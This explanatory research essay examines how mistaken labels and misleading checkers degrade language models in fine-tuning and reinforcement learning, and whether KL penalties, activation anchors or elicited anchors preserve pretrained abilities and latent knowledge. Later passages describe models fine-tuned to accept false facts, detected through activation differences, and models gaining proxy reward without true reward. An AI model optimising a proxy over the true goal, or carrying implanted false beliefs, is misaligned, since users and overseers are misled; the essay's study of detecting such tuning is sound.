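Bad labels can make a model worse. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three base models on 50,000 answers, mostly in mathematics and about half of them wrong. They compared average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Before tuning | Tuned on unchecked answers | Tuned on answers GPT-4o judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 |
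| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 |

All three got worse with the unchecked answers and slightly better with the checked ones, so the damage seems to have come from the quality of the answers rather than from fine-tuning itself. Wang and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the best validation score from each run, but this early stopping didn't prevent the losses. They didn't try a KL penalty or weight averaging, either of which might have limited the damage, since the original Qwen2.5-7B already gave many of the right answers.

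Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the same problem for reinforcement learning. They describe a checker by

J = (share of right answers it accepts) − (share of wrong answers it accepts).

In their model, training lowers the probability of a wrong answer if J is above zero and raises it if J is below zero. A KL penalty stops this change at an intermediate point. When J is negative, meaning the checker is misleading, even a very weak penalty prevents complete collapse, but the error rate still ends up higher than the reference model's, however strong the penalty is.

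Rad and colleagues tested the first half of this theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and flipping the checker's verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the test problems. Training with a perfect checker raised this to 20.8 per cent, while training with one that accepted 60 per cent of wrong programs and 50 per cent of right ones (J = −0.1) lowered it to 0.16 per cent. A slightly misleading checker therefore removed almost all of the model's existing ability. They switched off the KL penalty for these runs, so their predictions about it remain untested.

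J can differ from question to question. Trainers who mark 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly have a J of 0.8 overall, but if the question about lemons is among the ten they mark wrongly, their J on it is −1. This may explain why studies of noisy rewards reach different conclusions. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that random errors in up to 20 per cent of rewards lowered a code-writing model's performance by about one percentage point or less, although their confidence intervals allow for larger losses. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues, however, that real labelling errors depend on the question. It also argues that an earlier study found models improving on labels it took to be entirely wrong mainly because many of those labels were right.

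A model's pretraining also affects how well it learns from bad labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted the labels for a fixed share of training questions. Once half or more of the labels were wrong, Llama models did worse on new mathematics questions, and Qwen models did worse on new graph puzzles. Qwen models, whose pretraining included much more mathematics, were less affected on mathematics. The Llama models earned nearly the same training rewards however many labels were wrong, which suggests that they were memorising the errors. Training included a KL penalty, but the study didn't vary its strength, so it doesn't show whether the penalty helped.

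A mathematical model from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, helps explain when staying close is useful. It assumes that the weak teacher's labels are biased but still related to the truth. If the strong student starts near enough to the correct solution, the pull towards it outweighs the teacher's bias as long as

d > φ/μ,

where d is the student's distance from the correct solution, φ limits the bias and μ measures the pull. Closer than that, the bias can win and progress stalls. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of partly trained Pythia and OLMo models, and found that students began to outperform their teachers only after enough pretraining.

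In this model, a student that starts further than φ/μ from the truth should move, so an anchor would only hold it back. A student that starts closer has little to gain from the teacher and should stay where it is. Developers can't tell which case applies unless they know how far the pretrained model is from the truth. The assumption about the teacher also fails for lemons, because the labels of trainers who always mark "yes" wrong point away from the truth.

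### What the penalties preserved in practice

The paper on plasticity-preserving penalties compares different KL penalties most directly. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat, using another model to score the chat responses. They measured how much mathematical ability survived, on a scale where 100 is the score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training with no penalty.

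| Penalty during chat training | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68 | 26 | −340 |
| Forward KL | 71 | 73 | 45 |
| Forward KL among correct answers only | 72 | 75 | 46 |

The forward penalties preserved a good deal of ability in all three models. The standard reverse penalty did worse as the models grew, and on the largest it was worse than using no penalty. The score of −340 may exaggerate the harm, because the scale divides by the loss that occurred without a penalty, and a small loss inflates the result. Still, a KL penalty does not guarantee that a model will keep its abilities.

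The researchers propose the method in the last row, which preserves only the relative probabilities of the answers that a checker accepts. This lets training remove the model's mistakes, but it would make the method the worst choice if the checker were mistaken. The researchers prove that the optimum gives all the probability to accepted answers, however strong the penalty is. If the checker accepts only "no", the probability of "yes" goes to zero, even if it began at 0.7. An ordinary penalty with β = 2 would leave it at 0.59.

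Other results suggest that the penalty itself may add little. Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments that measured both the proxy reward used in training and the true reward it stood for. At the same distance from the pretrained model, an explicit KL penalty gave the model more proxy reward but no more true reward. The penalty often made little difference compared with stopping training at that distance.

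### Keeping the internal features intact

An anchor might still help indirectly. If the tuned model's activations continue to encode the link between lemons and health, researchers could later detect it with a probe, or better-informed trainers could tune the model to use it.

The simplest way to preserve those features is to keep a copy of the pretrained weights. Researchers can probe the copy or start again from it, however much tuning changed the model. Anchoring matters more if they want to probe the tuned model itself, for instance to check its answers during use, or if the tuned model has learned useful things that the copy lacks.

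A little tuning can greatly damage stored facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes models that learned facts about one set of individuals and were then trained on another. In the first few hundred steps of the new training, their recall of the old facts collapsed, while they learned very little about the new individuals. A simplified model without attention layers behaved the same way, which suggests that the cause is changes in the feed-forward layers, where these models store such associations. Stopping early would have helped little, because most of the loss happened at the start. Mixing some of the old data into the new partly prevented the loss.

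A small change in the weights can also cause an easily detected change in the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, including 20 trained to accept false facts. Its method compares each model's activations with the original model's on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. Adding the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes makes it produce text like its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

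Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed these traces, though the models sometimes learned the intended material less well. The traces are also useful. If trainers had taught a model that lemons are useless against scurvy, the comparison might show that its training concerned lemons and scurvy, but not whether what it was taught was true.

A KL penalty compares only output probabilities, and two networks can produce the same outputs from different activations, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that features are preserved. Developers could instead penalise changes in the activations. The theory in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* amounts to an extreme version of this, since it holds the strong model's representation fixed and trains only a function that turns it into answers. A probe on those activations would work exactly as well after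 tuning as before.

This kind of anchor suits latent knowledge better than a penalty on outputs. If the representation contains both the log-keepers' opinion and the evidence from the logs, training can switch the answer from one to the other without altering either. But the labels still determine which one the model uses, and mistaken trainers would give labels that favor the opinion. An anchor on the weights has a similar weakness, because a small change may switch the answer in either direction.

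Another option is to anchor the model to answers that an elicitation method has already drawn out, replacing π₀ in the formula with the elicited probabilities. If elicitation had raised "yes" from 0.1 to 0.7, a penalty with β = 2 would keep it at 0.59 despite the trainers' mistake. Elicitation would still have to find the answer, because the anchor would only protect it. The methods that Canavan and colleagues tested often followed the most salient feature, so the anchor might preserve the log-keepers' opinion even when the trainers knew better.

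No one seems to have published a test of any of these anchors on facts beyond human knowledge. Researchers could run a small one by building two sets of ships' logs in which an invented cargo prevents sickness, with 30 per cent of the log-keepers denying that it helps in one set and 90 per cent in the other. They could then pretrain a model on each set and train both models on mistaken labels with several strengths of penalty. The formula already predicts roughly how the answers would change, but not whether a probe could still find the link between the cargo and the crews' health, or whether a few correct labels would then be enough to get the model to report it.
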